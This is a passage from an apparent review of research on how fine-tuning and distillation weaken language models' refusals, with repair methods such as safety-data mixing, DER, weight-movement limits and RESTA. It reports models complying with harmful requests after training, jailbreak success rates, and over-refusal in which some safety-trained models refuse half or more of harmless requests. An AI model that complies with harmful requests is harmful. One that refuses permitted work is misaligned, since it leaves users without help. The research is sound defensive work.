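| Student | All languages, before | All languages, after | Low-resource, before | Low-resource, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
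| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 14.1% |

After training, Llama and Gemma gave unsafe answers to similar shares of the prompts in low-resource languages, but testing them before training as well showed that the causes differed. Llama already gave unsafe answers to a fifth of these prompts, and the training barely changed that. Gemma's rate more than tripled, so most of its unsafe answers resulted from the training.

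Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the rises in Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's overall rise could easily have been due to chance. Three larger students also became less safe, with the rate rising by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result, and lower learning rates didn't improve safety overall.

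The researchers attribute much of the damage to the kind of answers the teacher, o1-mini, gave. Gemma-3-12B classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject while staying safe, such as discussions of controversial history and careful replies to risky role-play. A student model may learn from boundary answers to engage with dangerous subjects without learning the teacher's limits.

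When the students trained only on the simple refusals, the rate of unsafe answers fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their original rates. Gemma's rate was 12.0%, lower than 21.6% but more than double its original rate. No student improved overall until Lemofouet and colleagues removed the boundary answers, though they describe the distillation as improving resistance to jailbreaks.

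Removing them also made the training set much smaller, so less training could account for some of the improvement. The researchers didn't test harmless requests that sound risky, and a model trained only on thousands of short refusals may well refuse more requests of every kind. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 70.4% to 62.6% after the full training and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals alone.

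Swahili and Javanese were in the test but not in the training data. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were invalid, meaning that they were irrelevant or not proper sentences. After training, invalid answers in these two languages became about 10% less common, and unsafe answers increased by a similar amount. Qwen had learned to write more coherently in both languages, and some of the newly coherent answers were harmful. The increase in unsafe answers is probably due more to Qwen's improved Swahili than to a loss of refusals, since a model that seldom produced a meaningful answer could seldom have refused.

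## Tuning for coding and medicine

A hospital or software company can adapt a finished chat model to clinical questions or programming by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples from the field. The fine-tuned model usually answers a larger share of harmful requests than the original, with increases ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. Some medical models, however, are safer than the general-purpose models they came from.

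### What specialist training rewards

MedQA, a widely used medical dataset, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and training on it makes a model more likely to give the correct answers. Code datasets contain programs and, like MedQA, no refusals, so training on either kind of data doesn't reward a model for continuing to refuse. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, suggest that training on clinical questions may make models less likely to refuse for this reason.

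Specialist subjects are also close to harmful ones. An exam question about a fatal drug interaction may differ from a poisoner's question only in its purpose, and both software testers and thieves can use a program that records keystrokes. Few questions in everyday data such as Alpaca are this similar to ones a model should refuse.

### Medical exam questions

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chat model separately on MedQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenOrca (general instructions), as baselines for a repair method. The table shows how often each version refused harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar sets.

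| Training data | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.0% | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| GSM8K | 64.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| OpenOrca | 63.0% | 65.5% | 60.5% |

These results have no matching figures from before training. Elsewhere in the paper, the original model complies with 7% of harmful requests, on a test that the paper doesn't name. Compliance and refusal rates add up to 100% in these results, so the model probably refused about 93% of harmful requests before training on MedQA and 62% to 67% afterwards.

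The three datasets gave almost the same result, so the medical data did no special damage. The loss looks like a general effect of fine-tuning with these settings. It is also larger than in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, where two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after fine-tuning as before.

The scoring is also in doubt. After training on MedQA, 65% of the replies to AdvBench counted as refusals, yet 42% scored at or near the maximum for harmfulness. These add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the replies counted as both. Either the scorer rated some refusals as severely harmful, or some of the "refusals" contained harmful answers. The model very likely refused less after training, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

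### Medicine, law and finance compared

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) tested whether some fields are riskier than others by training three small chat models separately on medical, legal and financial data. The medical set had 9,502 examples, from MedQA and a set of yes-or-no questions about research papers. The legal and financial sets had 15,000 each. All the runs used LoRA with the same main settings and made three passes through the data.

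Each model then received 200 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. A reply counted as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases such as "I cannot". The table shows harmful compliance, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before | After medicine | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
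| TinyLlama 1.1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing before training, so training could not reduce its refusals. In the other two models, the rate rose in all six cases, by 3.8 points on average. A test with 200 requests has a margin of error of about four points at these rates, so only Gemma's rise after medical training is clearly larger than chance could explain.

The medical set caused the largest rise in both models despite having the fewest examples. This doesn't quite establish that medicine is the riskiest field, because training on multiple-choice questions can make a model reply with a single letter, which a search for refusal phrases would count as compliance. The legal set also included multiple-choice questions and did little harm, but it may have taught the models less. Legal texts are long, and training cut examples off at 512 tokens, so some may have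 lost their answers.

Paramkusham also trained the models on deliberately flawed versions of the same data. About 60% of the examples had a misleading statement added, and some of the financial ones had the wrong answer. Harmful compliance in Gemma and Llama then rose by an average of 2.8 points, slightly less than with the clean data. Deliberate flaws in training data evidently don't always affect unrelated behaviour, though they did when models learned to write insecure code.

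An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama's harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 70.2% after legal training. The true figures were 8.5% and 10.2%. The list of phrases used to detect refusals had straight apostrophes, but after legal training the model wrote most of its refusals with curly ones, so the search missed them.

### Ordinary code

The evidence for code is older but more striking. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three chat models on 1,000 samples of public GitHub code in Python, C++, Java and PHP. Public code contains some bugs, but these samples had no planted vulnerabilities, unlike the data in the insecure-code experiments.

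The researchers then gave the models several kinds of harmful requests, about 50 of each. These included a coding request for a program to steal login details from gaming sites and a writing request for text that glamorised drug use. GPT-4o judged whether each model had answered or refused, and it matched the majority of three human judges at least 92% of the time.

| Model | Harmful code, before | Harmful code, after | Harmful text, before | Harmful text, after |
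|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 90.2% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's rise amounts to four requests and could be chance. The other two are much too large for that.

Jan and colleagues also trained copies of the models on 1,000 examples of summarising, translating or classifying text. This training never raised compliance with harmful coding requests by more than two points, and usually lowered it. The safety loss on coding requests therefore came from something about the code data, not from fine-tuning itself.

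Training on one task could still affect refusals on another. After training on code, Llama complied with 100% of requests to translate harmful text, up from 29.4%. It is less obvious that a model should refuse these requests, though, since a content moderator may well need to have a hateful message translated.

Llama's large safety loss may be partly due to its training settings. Jan and colleagues trained it with a batch size of 2, compared with 16 for the other models, and Qi and colleagues had found that smaller batches generally made safety losses worse. But Llama was trained for only one pass through the data, while the others were trained for five.

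The judge checked only whether a model had answered, so a program that would never run counted the same as working malware. A model trained on raw code may have become more likely to answer any coding request with code. The study also included no harmless coding requests that sound risky, such as a request for a tool to test one's own network security. The safety loss could therefore mean that the model had become less inclined to refuse risky-sounding requests, worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or both.

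Two later studies found similar effects. Alssum and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Mistral 7B complied with harmful requests more often after training on benign code. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, on apparently benign tasks made them less likely to refuse harmful ones. This held across several models and kinds of task.

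Llama-2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and the three models that Jan and colleagues tested date from 2024, so the size of these losses may not carry over to current coding models.

### Harm that a general test can miss

The code-trained Llama answered nine out of ten requests for harmful code, but its compliance with harmful writing requests rose only from 0% to 4%. Someone who had tested it only on the writing requests might have judged it safe.

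A broad test that includes some coding requests would help only a little. Malware is one of 11 equal categories in HEx-PHI, so if a model went from refusing every malware request to answering every one, with no other change, the share of all requests it answered would rise by only nine percentage points. A developer would have to look at each category separately, and the 30 requests in each give only a rough estimate.

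General safety tests have a further weakness in medicine, because they consist mostly of openly malicious requests and include few that are dangerous without sounding so. For example, an instruction to turn up the oxygen on a life-support machine may save a patient or kill one.

### Medical models in a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto built a test for this kind of harm. In their simulation, a language model controls a robot attendant in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The model receives a command and either chooses an action for the robot or refuses. The test has 270 harmful commands in nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

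Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose originals. Seven broke the principles less often than their originals did. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The table shows the patterns the researchers highlight.

| Medical model | Original | Violations compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
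| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Fewer |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | More |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | More |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | More |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 | More |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 | Fewer |

The average is close to zero because the changes partly cancel out, so it doesn't show that medical training has no effect on safety. The medical models UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM both have versions built from Llama 3, but their safety changed in opposite directions. The difference must come from how their developers trained them.

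Nakao and Takemoto conclude that medical training can preserve safety if developers design it to. UltraMedical's result is consistent with that, but the study doesn't compare what the training sets contained, so it can't show what made UltraMedical safer. Its developers may have included more refusals in the training set, or the improvement may be a side effect of something else.

All 14 comparisons have this problem. Each compares two finished products that may differ in the number of refusals in the training data, the amount of preference training, and whether the developers started from a base model or a chat model. The choice of starting model also complicated the comparisons of DeepSeek's distilled students. Even the two MedGemma models differ in more than size, since the 4-billion-parameter model also reads medical images and the 27-billion-parameter version in this test handles only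 text. The experiments with MedQA are more limited, but their training data are known.

Most of the original models also refused few harmful commands, so tuning could not make them much less safe. The 17 Llama-based models in the study, which include many of the medical ones, had an average violation rate of 80.7%, and every one exceeded 60%.

These rates may be high partly because the models did not recognise the harm. Most model families refused commands involving theft or the destruction of equipment more often than commands to delay an emergency response or tamper with a device. The latter can look like ordinary clinical instructions. Medical training might help a model recognise such dangers but also make it more willing to obey. The violation rate combines these effects, so it could stay the same even if both occurred.

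Testing models on harmless commands could help separate these effects. Nakao and Takemoto wrote a harmless version of each of the 270 commands and tested all 72 models in their study on them, but they didn't compare how often the medical models and their originals refused these versions. MedGemma 4B refused only 7.0% of the harmless commands and had a violation rate above 80% on the harmful ones, so it evidently refused few commands of either kind.

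The robot test also differs from ordinary chat because models must reply with commands in a fixed, machine-readable format, which Nakao and Takemoto suggest may itself weaken refusals. None of these medical studies gave the same models both a general and a medical test before and after training, so it is unclear whether medical training weakens refusals of medical harm first, as code training did with harmful code.

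### Several fields in succession

Companies may adapt one model repeatedly as their needs change. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether the safety losses add up. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and general science, in that order. Each field had 5,000 examples, which the model went through three times in the main experiments. The table shows the model's safety score out of 100, averaged over five runs.

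| Stage | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 |
| After medicine | 78.3 |
| After law | 61.5 |
| After code | 43.6 |
| After finance | 32.7 |
| After science | 24.9 |

The order of the fields made little difference. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and the final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9, a spread not much larger than the variation between runs. Mistral-7B's score fell by a similar amount over the first three fields, from 88.7 to 39.2.

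These scores are not refusal rates, however. Each is an average of three measures:

$$\text{safety} = \frac{R + T + (100 - B)}{3}$$

R is the percentage of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that the model refuses, T is its truthfulness score on the TruthfulQA test, and B is its social bias score. Guo and colleagues give only the average at each stage.

More than half of the 47.8-point fall in the average must have come from lower truthfulness or greater bias rather than lost refusals. After three fields, the model still refused 31.2% of harmful requests that carried a jailbreak, and it would presumably refuse at least as many without one. R can therefore have fallen by at most about 69 points, which would lower the average by 23.

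Such a large change in those two measures would be surprising. The model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. In Paramkusham's experiments, training on a single field never lowered truthfulness by more than seven points.

The starting average of 91.4 is also hard to explain, because it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 even if the refusal and bias scores were perfect. Paramkusham's three models scored between 37 and 53 before training, though on a multiple-choice version of the truthfulness test that may not be directly comparable. Without separate results for the three measures, the experiment is good evidence that the combined score falls with each new field but weak evidence of how many refusals the model lost.

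It also leaves open whether the number of fields matters or only the amount of training. By the end of the third field, the model had trained on 15,000 examples, and no comparison model trained on 15,000 examples from a single field. In several of the experiments with one dataset, extra passes didn't make models less safe, so new material may do more damage than repetition. Testing that would require the same amount of training on one field and on several.

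## Keeping and restoring refusals

Developers can preserve refusals by changing the training data or the training step, or restore them afterwards in the finished model. Several repairs bring harmful compliance back to about its original level, at least in the tests their developers chose. The repairs differ more in their side effects, which can be a partial loss of the new ability, more over-refusal or both.

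### Mixing safety examples into the new data

The simplest repair is to add some refusals to the new training data. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on the 1,000 worked solutions behind s1.1-7B, plus 50 examples from STAR-1 in which a model reasons about a request in light of AI companies' usage policies. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the 50 examples. Scores on graduate-level science and competition mathematics did not fall. With Llama-3-8B, the same method gave a rate of 8.1% instead of 81.7%.

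The examples covered only plain harmful requests, and the protection was weaker against disguised ones. On WildJailbreak, the share of prompts the Qwen model answered fell from 90.7% to 19.7% after retraining, and the retrained Llama model still answered 24.6%. Using all of STAR-1 reduced the Llama figure only to 21.4%, so more examples of the same kind would not have helped much.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) reuses old safety data in a more exact form. Alssum and colleagues took it from research on continual learning, which studies how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. For each of a few hundred harmful prompts, the developer stores a refusal and the original model's logits *z*, the raw scores it gave to every possible next token. Training then minimises

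$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\text{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. The second grows as the model's current logits on the stored prompts drift from the old ones, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Logits hold more information than the text of a refusal because they also show how likely the model was to say something else.

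Alssum and colleagues compared DER with several other methods:

- A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them only to correct the training steps. If a step would raise the loss on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the part that conflicts.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores nothing. It keeps the model's last-layer activations on the new task close to those of the original model.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in safety training.
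- MagMax merges weights after training. For each weight, it compares the change from safety training with the change from the new task and keeps the larger one.

The table shows the results for Llama-2 after training on clean data. DER's store was 5% of the size of the new dataset.

| Method | Harmful compliance, mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful compliance, code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
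| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The two methods in the table that keep safety examples did best, and the models lost so little ability that the difference could be chance. With DER, the model lost 2.8 points on a 500-problem mathematics test and solved three fewer of 164 coding problems. EWC, which protects individual weights, did much worse. It left most of the damage from mathematics training in place, and the model lost more than half of its coding ability.

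DER was also tested for over-refusal, but only in models trained on data that was 10% harmful. After ordinary training on mathematics mixed with that share of harmful data, Llama-2 answered 76.7% of harmful requests and refused 1.3% of harmless ones that sounded risky. With DER, it answered 2.3% and refused 14.4%. If every answer not judged harmful counts as a refusal, the separation between harmful and harmless requests (d′) rises from roughly 1.5 to 3.1, so DER did more than make the model refuse more of everything. LwF had a better balance, answering 2.7% of the harmful requests and refusing 3.0% of the harmless ones. But when the harmful share of the data doubled, the model trained with LwF answered 55.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for DER.

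### Limiting how far training moves the weights

Ma and colleagues tried to protect very small models during distillation without any safety data. Their first step, Slow Tuning, caps how far the weights θ can move in one pass through the training data. If a pass moves them further than a limit τ, Slow Tuning keeps the direction of the move but shortens it:

$$\hat\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \tau\,\frac{\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i}{\lVert\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\rVert}$$

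They set τ to 0.1, so a pass that moved the weights by a distance of 10 would keep only a hundredth of its effect.

The second step, Low-Entropy Masking, leaves out tokens that the student can already predict with confidence. Entropy measures the student's uncertainty about the next token:

$$H(r_t) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here *p(v)* is the probability that the student gives to token *v*. (The paper's own formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake.) After "48/2 =", for example, a student that gives "24" nearly all the probability has an entropy close to zero. The method ignores the half of the rationale's tokens with the lowest entropy:

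$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell(A \mid Q \oplus R) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell(r_t \mid Q \oplus R_{<t})\,\mathbb{1}[H(r_t) > \epsilon]$$

The last factor is 1 for tokens above the cut-off ε and 0 for the rest. The table compares the combined method with ordinary distillation. All the training problems came from BIG-Bench Hard, and the last two columns show averages over four other reasoning tests.

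| Model | Safe replies, original | Safe, ordinary | Safe, protected | BIG-Bench Hard, ordinary | BIG-Bench Hard, protected | Other tests, ordinary | Other tests, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0% | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% | 36.0% | 52.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 47.1% | 33.1% | 29.8% | 32.7% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 71.3% | 45.0% | 66.3% | 52.1% | 24.1% | 24.2% | 25.2% |

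All three models stayed about as safe as before, but they learned much less from the teacher. Qwen, which started at 16.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, made only about 40% of the gain that ordinary distillation gave it. On the other tests, the protected models did slightly better. Ma and colleagues suggest that the method replaces rote copying with understanding. A developer who wants a model for one kind of problem would still lose much of the improvement on that problem.

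It is less clear why the method works. Ma and colleagues expected a model to stay safe as long as its weights stayed near their starting point. With a cap of 0.1 per pass, the weights should be no more than 1.0 from that point after ten passes, but Qwen's moved 2.9 and Llama's moved 14.4, close to the 18.1 that Llama's moved in ordinary distillation. This is probably because Ma and colleagues trained with LoRA and shortened the changes to its two matrices separately, which shrinks their product by less than the formula requires. Llama still kept most of its safe replies. Loosening the cap also tended to make Qwen safer, and with τ at 10, its share of safe replies reached 95% after the second pass.

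Masking may account for more of the effect than Slow Tuning. Qwen's share of safe replies fell from 68.8% to 63.8% without Slow Tuning and to 55.0% without masking. However, the test had only 80 prompts, so even the larger drop could be due to chance.

### Penalising movement towards compliance

The Safety-Direction Penalty of Zhu and colleagues leaves the weights free to move but discourages one kind of effect. It adds a term to the loss based on displacement, the distance *d* that training moves a layer's activations along the safety direction:

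$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

*M* is the set of penalised layers, and γ, the strength of the penalty, was 0.5. Because the displacement is squared, movement either way along the safety direction adds to the loss, while movement at right angles to it adds nothing. Zhu and colleagues run each worked solution through the model twice, with and without the LoRA matrices, to measure *d*. They use harmful prompts to find the safety direction before training, but not during training.

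They began with the layers that ordinary reasoning training had changed most for harmful requests compared with harmless ones. These were layers 15 to 19 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and layers 20 to 26 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful compliance | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 25.3% | 35.7% |
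| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 to 19 | 11.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 to 23 | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original model | 10.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 20.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 and 21 | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 to 26 | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 to 32 | 10.0% | 25.9% |

The first choice of layers was enough for the 7B model but did little for the 3B model. In the 3B model, displacement in layers 20 to 26 fell to almost nothing, but the layers after them moved about as far towards compliance as they had without any penalty (an average of −3.0, compared with −2.8). The penalty covers only the chosen layers, so training could still shift the activations through the LoRA matrices in later layers. When Zhu and colleagues penalised only layers 20 and 21, movement in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large as before.

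The 7B model did not have this problem because its drift was simpler. From layer 15 onward, all of the drift pointed towards compliance, and suppressing it in layers 15 to 19 removed 99% of the drift in the next five layers. Those later layers had presumably been passing on a shift that began earlier. In the 3B model, the drift in the later layers changed sign from one layer to another and was about 12 times as large as in layers 20 to 26, so it had to be penalised directly. Extending the penalised range to layers 19 to 32 returned harmful compliance to its original 10.0%.

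A wider range of layers isn't always better. In the 7B model, adding layers 20 to 23 pushed harmful compliance back up to 19.3%, and drift in the first layer beyond the range more than doubled. Finding the right range takes several training runs. Zhu and colleagues also used the same 300 HEx-PHI requests to choose the layers and to report the results, which probably makes the penalty look better than it would on new requests.

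The two models also became safer in different ways. The 3B model reasoned before all of its answers to harmful requests, and the share of those answers that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%. The 7B model reasoned about only 18% of harmful requests, down from 60%, but 42% of the answers it gave after reasoning were still harmful. A developer who forced that model to reason every time, as Yong and Bach did with theirs, might lose most of the protection.

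On the science questions, both models ended slightly below their originals. The differences are within the margin of error, but developers train models on worked solutions to raise such scores. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that sound risky, so either method may have lowered the threshold for refusing instead of preserving the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Both teams tested their methods only on reasoning training.

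### The "safety tax"

A developer can also leave the reasoning training unchanged and teach the model to refuse afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what the model loses as a result. All the weights of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, built on the same Qwen chat model, were trained for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. The two datasets used were DirectRefusal, where every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

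The table shows results for s1.1-32B. Harmful compliance is measured on 1,000 BeaverTails questions, and the reasoning score averages three mathematics and science tests.

| Stage | Harmful compliance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The smallest drop was in DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which lost one point on graduate-level science questions after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful compliance fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on the same questions and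 became no safer.

Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But the model may simply have forgotten some of its reasoning ability during safety training, as it had forgotten to refuse during reasoning training. The safety data contained no mathematics problems, so the model wasn't rewarded for continuing to solve them, and reasoning training hadn't rewarded it for continuing to refuse.

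Yong and Bach's 7B experiment supports this reading. They used the same 1,000 worked solutions and a smaller model from the same Qwen family, and found no loss of reasoning when they mixed the safety examples in from the start. But they used 50 safety examples instead of 1,000, so the amount may matter as well as the order.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Fraser and colleagues found with everyday requests that fine-tuning a model on its own answers does less damage than fine-tuning it on someone else's. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a second round of safety training. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt telling the reasoning model that the prompt is harmful and it should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts as usual. The researchers discard any answers that Llama Guard 3 flags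 as unsafe and train the model on the rest with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

This works only if the model can still recognise harm and write a refusal, which fits the evidence from probes and chains of thought. It would not help a base model that never had safety training.

Lee, Park and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own answers. Let *p* be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, α the probability that the filter accepts one of them, and *p⁺* the distribution of its accepted answers. For any training data *r* made up only of acceptable answers,

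$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log\alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right does not depend on the data, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p⁺*. Of all safe data, the model's own accepted answers therefore require the smallest change in its distribution of answers. Strictly, this holds only for the harmless prompts, because the added instruction alters the answers to the harmful ones. A small change in that distribution also does not guarantee that the model keeps its reasoning ability.

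Swapping safety data between two models of similar size gives more direct evidence. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on data written by DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, compared with half a point when it trained on data it had written itself.

The table compares ThinkSafe with three other safety datasets in two models. Harmful compliance is measured on StrongREJECT, the harmless requests are XSTest's safe prompts, and the reasoning score averages four tests. The values of d′ and c are rough because every answer that Llama Guard did not flag counts as a refusal.

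| Model and safety data | Harmful compliance | Harmless refused | d′ | c | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 36.1% | 1.2% | 2.6 | 1.0 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DirectRefusal | 5.8% | 61.6% | 1.3 | −0.9 | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SafeChain | 57.5% | 1.6% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 | 7.7% | 10.8% | 2.7 | −0.1 | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe | 9.6% | 2.0% | 3.4 | 0.4 | 64.4% |
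| DeepSeek Llama-8B, none | 54.0% | 0.4% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B, DirectRefusal | 0.6% | 50.0% | 2.5 | −1.2 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B, SafeChain | 46.3% | 1.6% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B, STAR-1 | 3.5% | 12.0% | 3.0 | −0.3 | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B, ThinkSafe | 26.5% | 1.6% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 67.6% |

DirectRefusal training gives excellent results on harmful requests, but it can also make models refuse many harmless ones. In the DeepSeek model, it shifted the threshold for refusing without changing how well the model separated harmful from harmless requests, so the model refused half of the harmless ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, it shifted the threshold and also reduced the separation. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, refused 83.6% of the harmless requests after the same training.

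ThinkSafe barely reduced reasoning ability and added few needless refusals. It also made Qwen3-1.7B clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the DeepSeek model still answered more than a quarter of the StrongREJECT requests after ThinkSafe, compared with 3.5% after STAR-1. Someone who cares most about preventing harmful answers might prefer STAR-1 for that model and accept the loss of 3 points in reasoning.

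The comparison also favours ThinkSafe in one respect. Llama Guard 3 chose its training examples and then judged the answers to harmful requests, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that particular judge. (A different classifier counted the refusals of harmless requests.)

These results suggest that a large safety tax is avoidable. After training on the DirectRefusal data, s1.1-32B lost 31 points, but Qwen3-1.7B lost less than one, the DeepSeek model lost about five, and Qwen3-8B gained two. Both the models and the training methods differed. Lee, Park and colleagues used LoRA, while Huang, Hu and colleagues had changed all the weights. How much the second round of training changes the model may matter as much as the data's content.

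Safety training can also make a model less safe when it already refuses most harmful requests. Qwen3-8B answered 4.5% of StrongREJECT requests before SafeChain training and 39.0% afterward.

### Adding safety back by arithmetic

Two repairs change the weights of a finished model without retraining it. The first, RESTA, comes from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, and works much like the chat vector that restored refusals in Chinese models. It adds a safety vector to the adapted model:

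$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here θ_safe is the original chat model and γ is 0.5. A chat vector is the chat model minus the base model, so it includes helpfulness and conversational style as well as safety. To isolate safety, Bhardwaj and colleagues made an unsafe version of Llama-2-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. This version can still hold a conversation, so subtracting it from the original should leave mainly what made the original refuse.

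In some versions, they first set a random 30% of the weight changes from the adaptation to zero and enlarged the rest to compensate. Fine-tuning makes many weight changes that the new task doesn't need, and removing some of them lets the safety vector have more effect.

RESTA has been tried on a wider range of adaptations than any other repair here. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapted Llama-2-Chat to instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, to code and to mathematics, and used the same safety vector for all five. On three existing sets of harmful questions, RESTA reduced average harmful compliance from 18.6% to 5.1% in the models trained with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned models. It also reduced harmful compliance by more than 20 percentage points on questions in Vietnamese, a language not used in the adaptation. They report that the models kept most of their performance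 on the new tasks.

The paper's own test, CATQA, gives similar results (a drop from 33.6% to 12.2% with LoRA), but it is weaker evidence because it also supplied the 100 questions used to make the unsafe twin. All these figures are for harmful questions, so they don't show whether the vector restored the models' ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones or made them refuse more in general.

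SafeMERGE, from 2025, is more selective than adding one vector to every weight, because it merges only the layers of the adapted model that have departed from safe behaviour. MagMax is also selective, choosing weight by weight, but in tests by Alssum and colleagues it removed less of the harm than DER and reduced coding ability more. In vision-language models, by contrast, Lee, Kim and colleagues got their best balance from simple merging.

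### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

The second, more targeted way to edit a finished model is SPECTRA, which strengthens the refusal direction in a model adapted to a specialist field (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*).

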